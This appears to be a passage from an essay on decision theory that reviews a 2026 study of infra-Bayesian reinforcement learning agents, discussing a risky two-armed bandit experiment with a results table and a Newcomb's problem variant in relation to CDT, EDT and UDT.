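In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of agent, based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of belief for agents whose models may all be wrong. Like the buyer who used the maxmin rule in the Adversarial Offer, an infra-Bayesian agent can consider several probability distributions without deciding how likely each one is, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. When an observation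 rules out part of what might have happened, the agent adds the value of that part to a running total instead of discarding it, so its later rankings of policies agree with its earlier ones. Machina's agents stay consistent for a similar reason, because risks they have already borne still affect their preferences.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent in a gambling task without a predictor. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000 in "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents did. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected value. Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up compared with the best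 policy given full knowledge of the world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs, but no better than one with correct beliefs. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when pessimism is worthwhile than about the dispute between CDT and its rivals.

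Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy a reads this policy. It predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), which equals p if the predictor is perfect and 1/2 if it is guessing. The policy's average reward in dollars is therefore

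10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

Raising p, the probability of taking one box, from 0 to 1 changes the average reward by 20a − 11 dollars, which is positive if the accuracy a is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, and it earned the highest possible average reward.

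This agent had an advantage over the learners that Bell and colleagues studied because it already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy. Its special way of updating played no part in its success, since its observations didn't change its beliefs. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and let the prediction vary with each, as a follower of UDT would. A two-boxer would object to letting the prediction vary, for the usual reason.

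Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories in this problem, but they compared its rewards only with the calculated optimum, not with those of other agents. They argue that a follower of CDT would take both boxes and so miss the larger prize. They accept that a follower of EDT would take one box, but say she would do it for the wrong reason and could choose wrongly in similar problems. She too would switch at an accuracy of 0.55 under the evidential formula, so she would earn the same average reward as their agent at every accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show which of them has the better reason.
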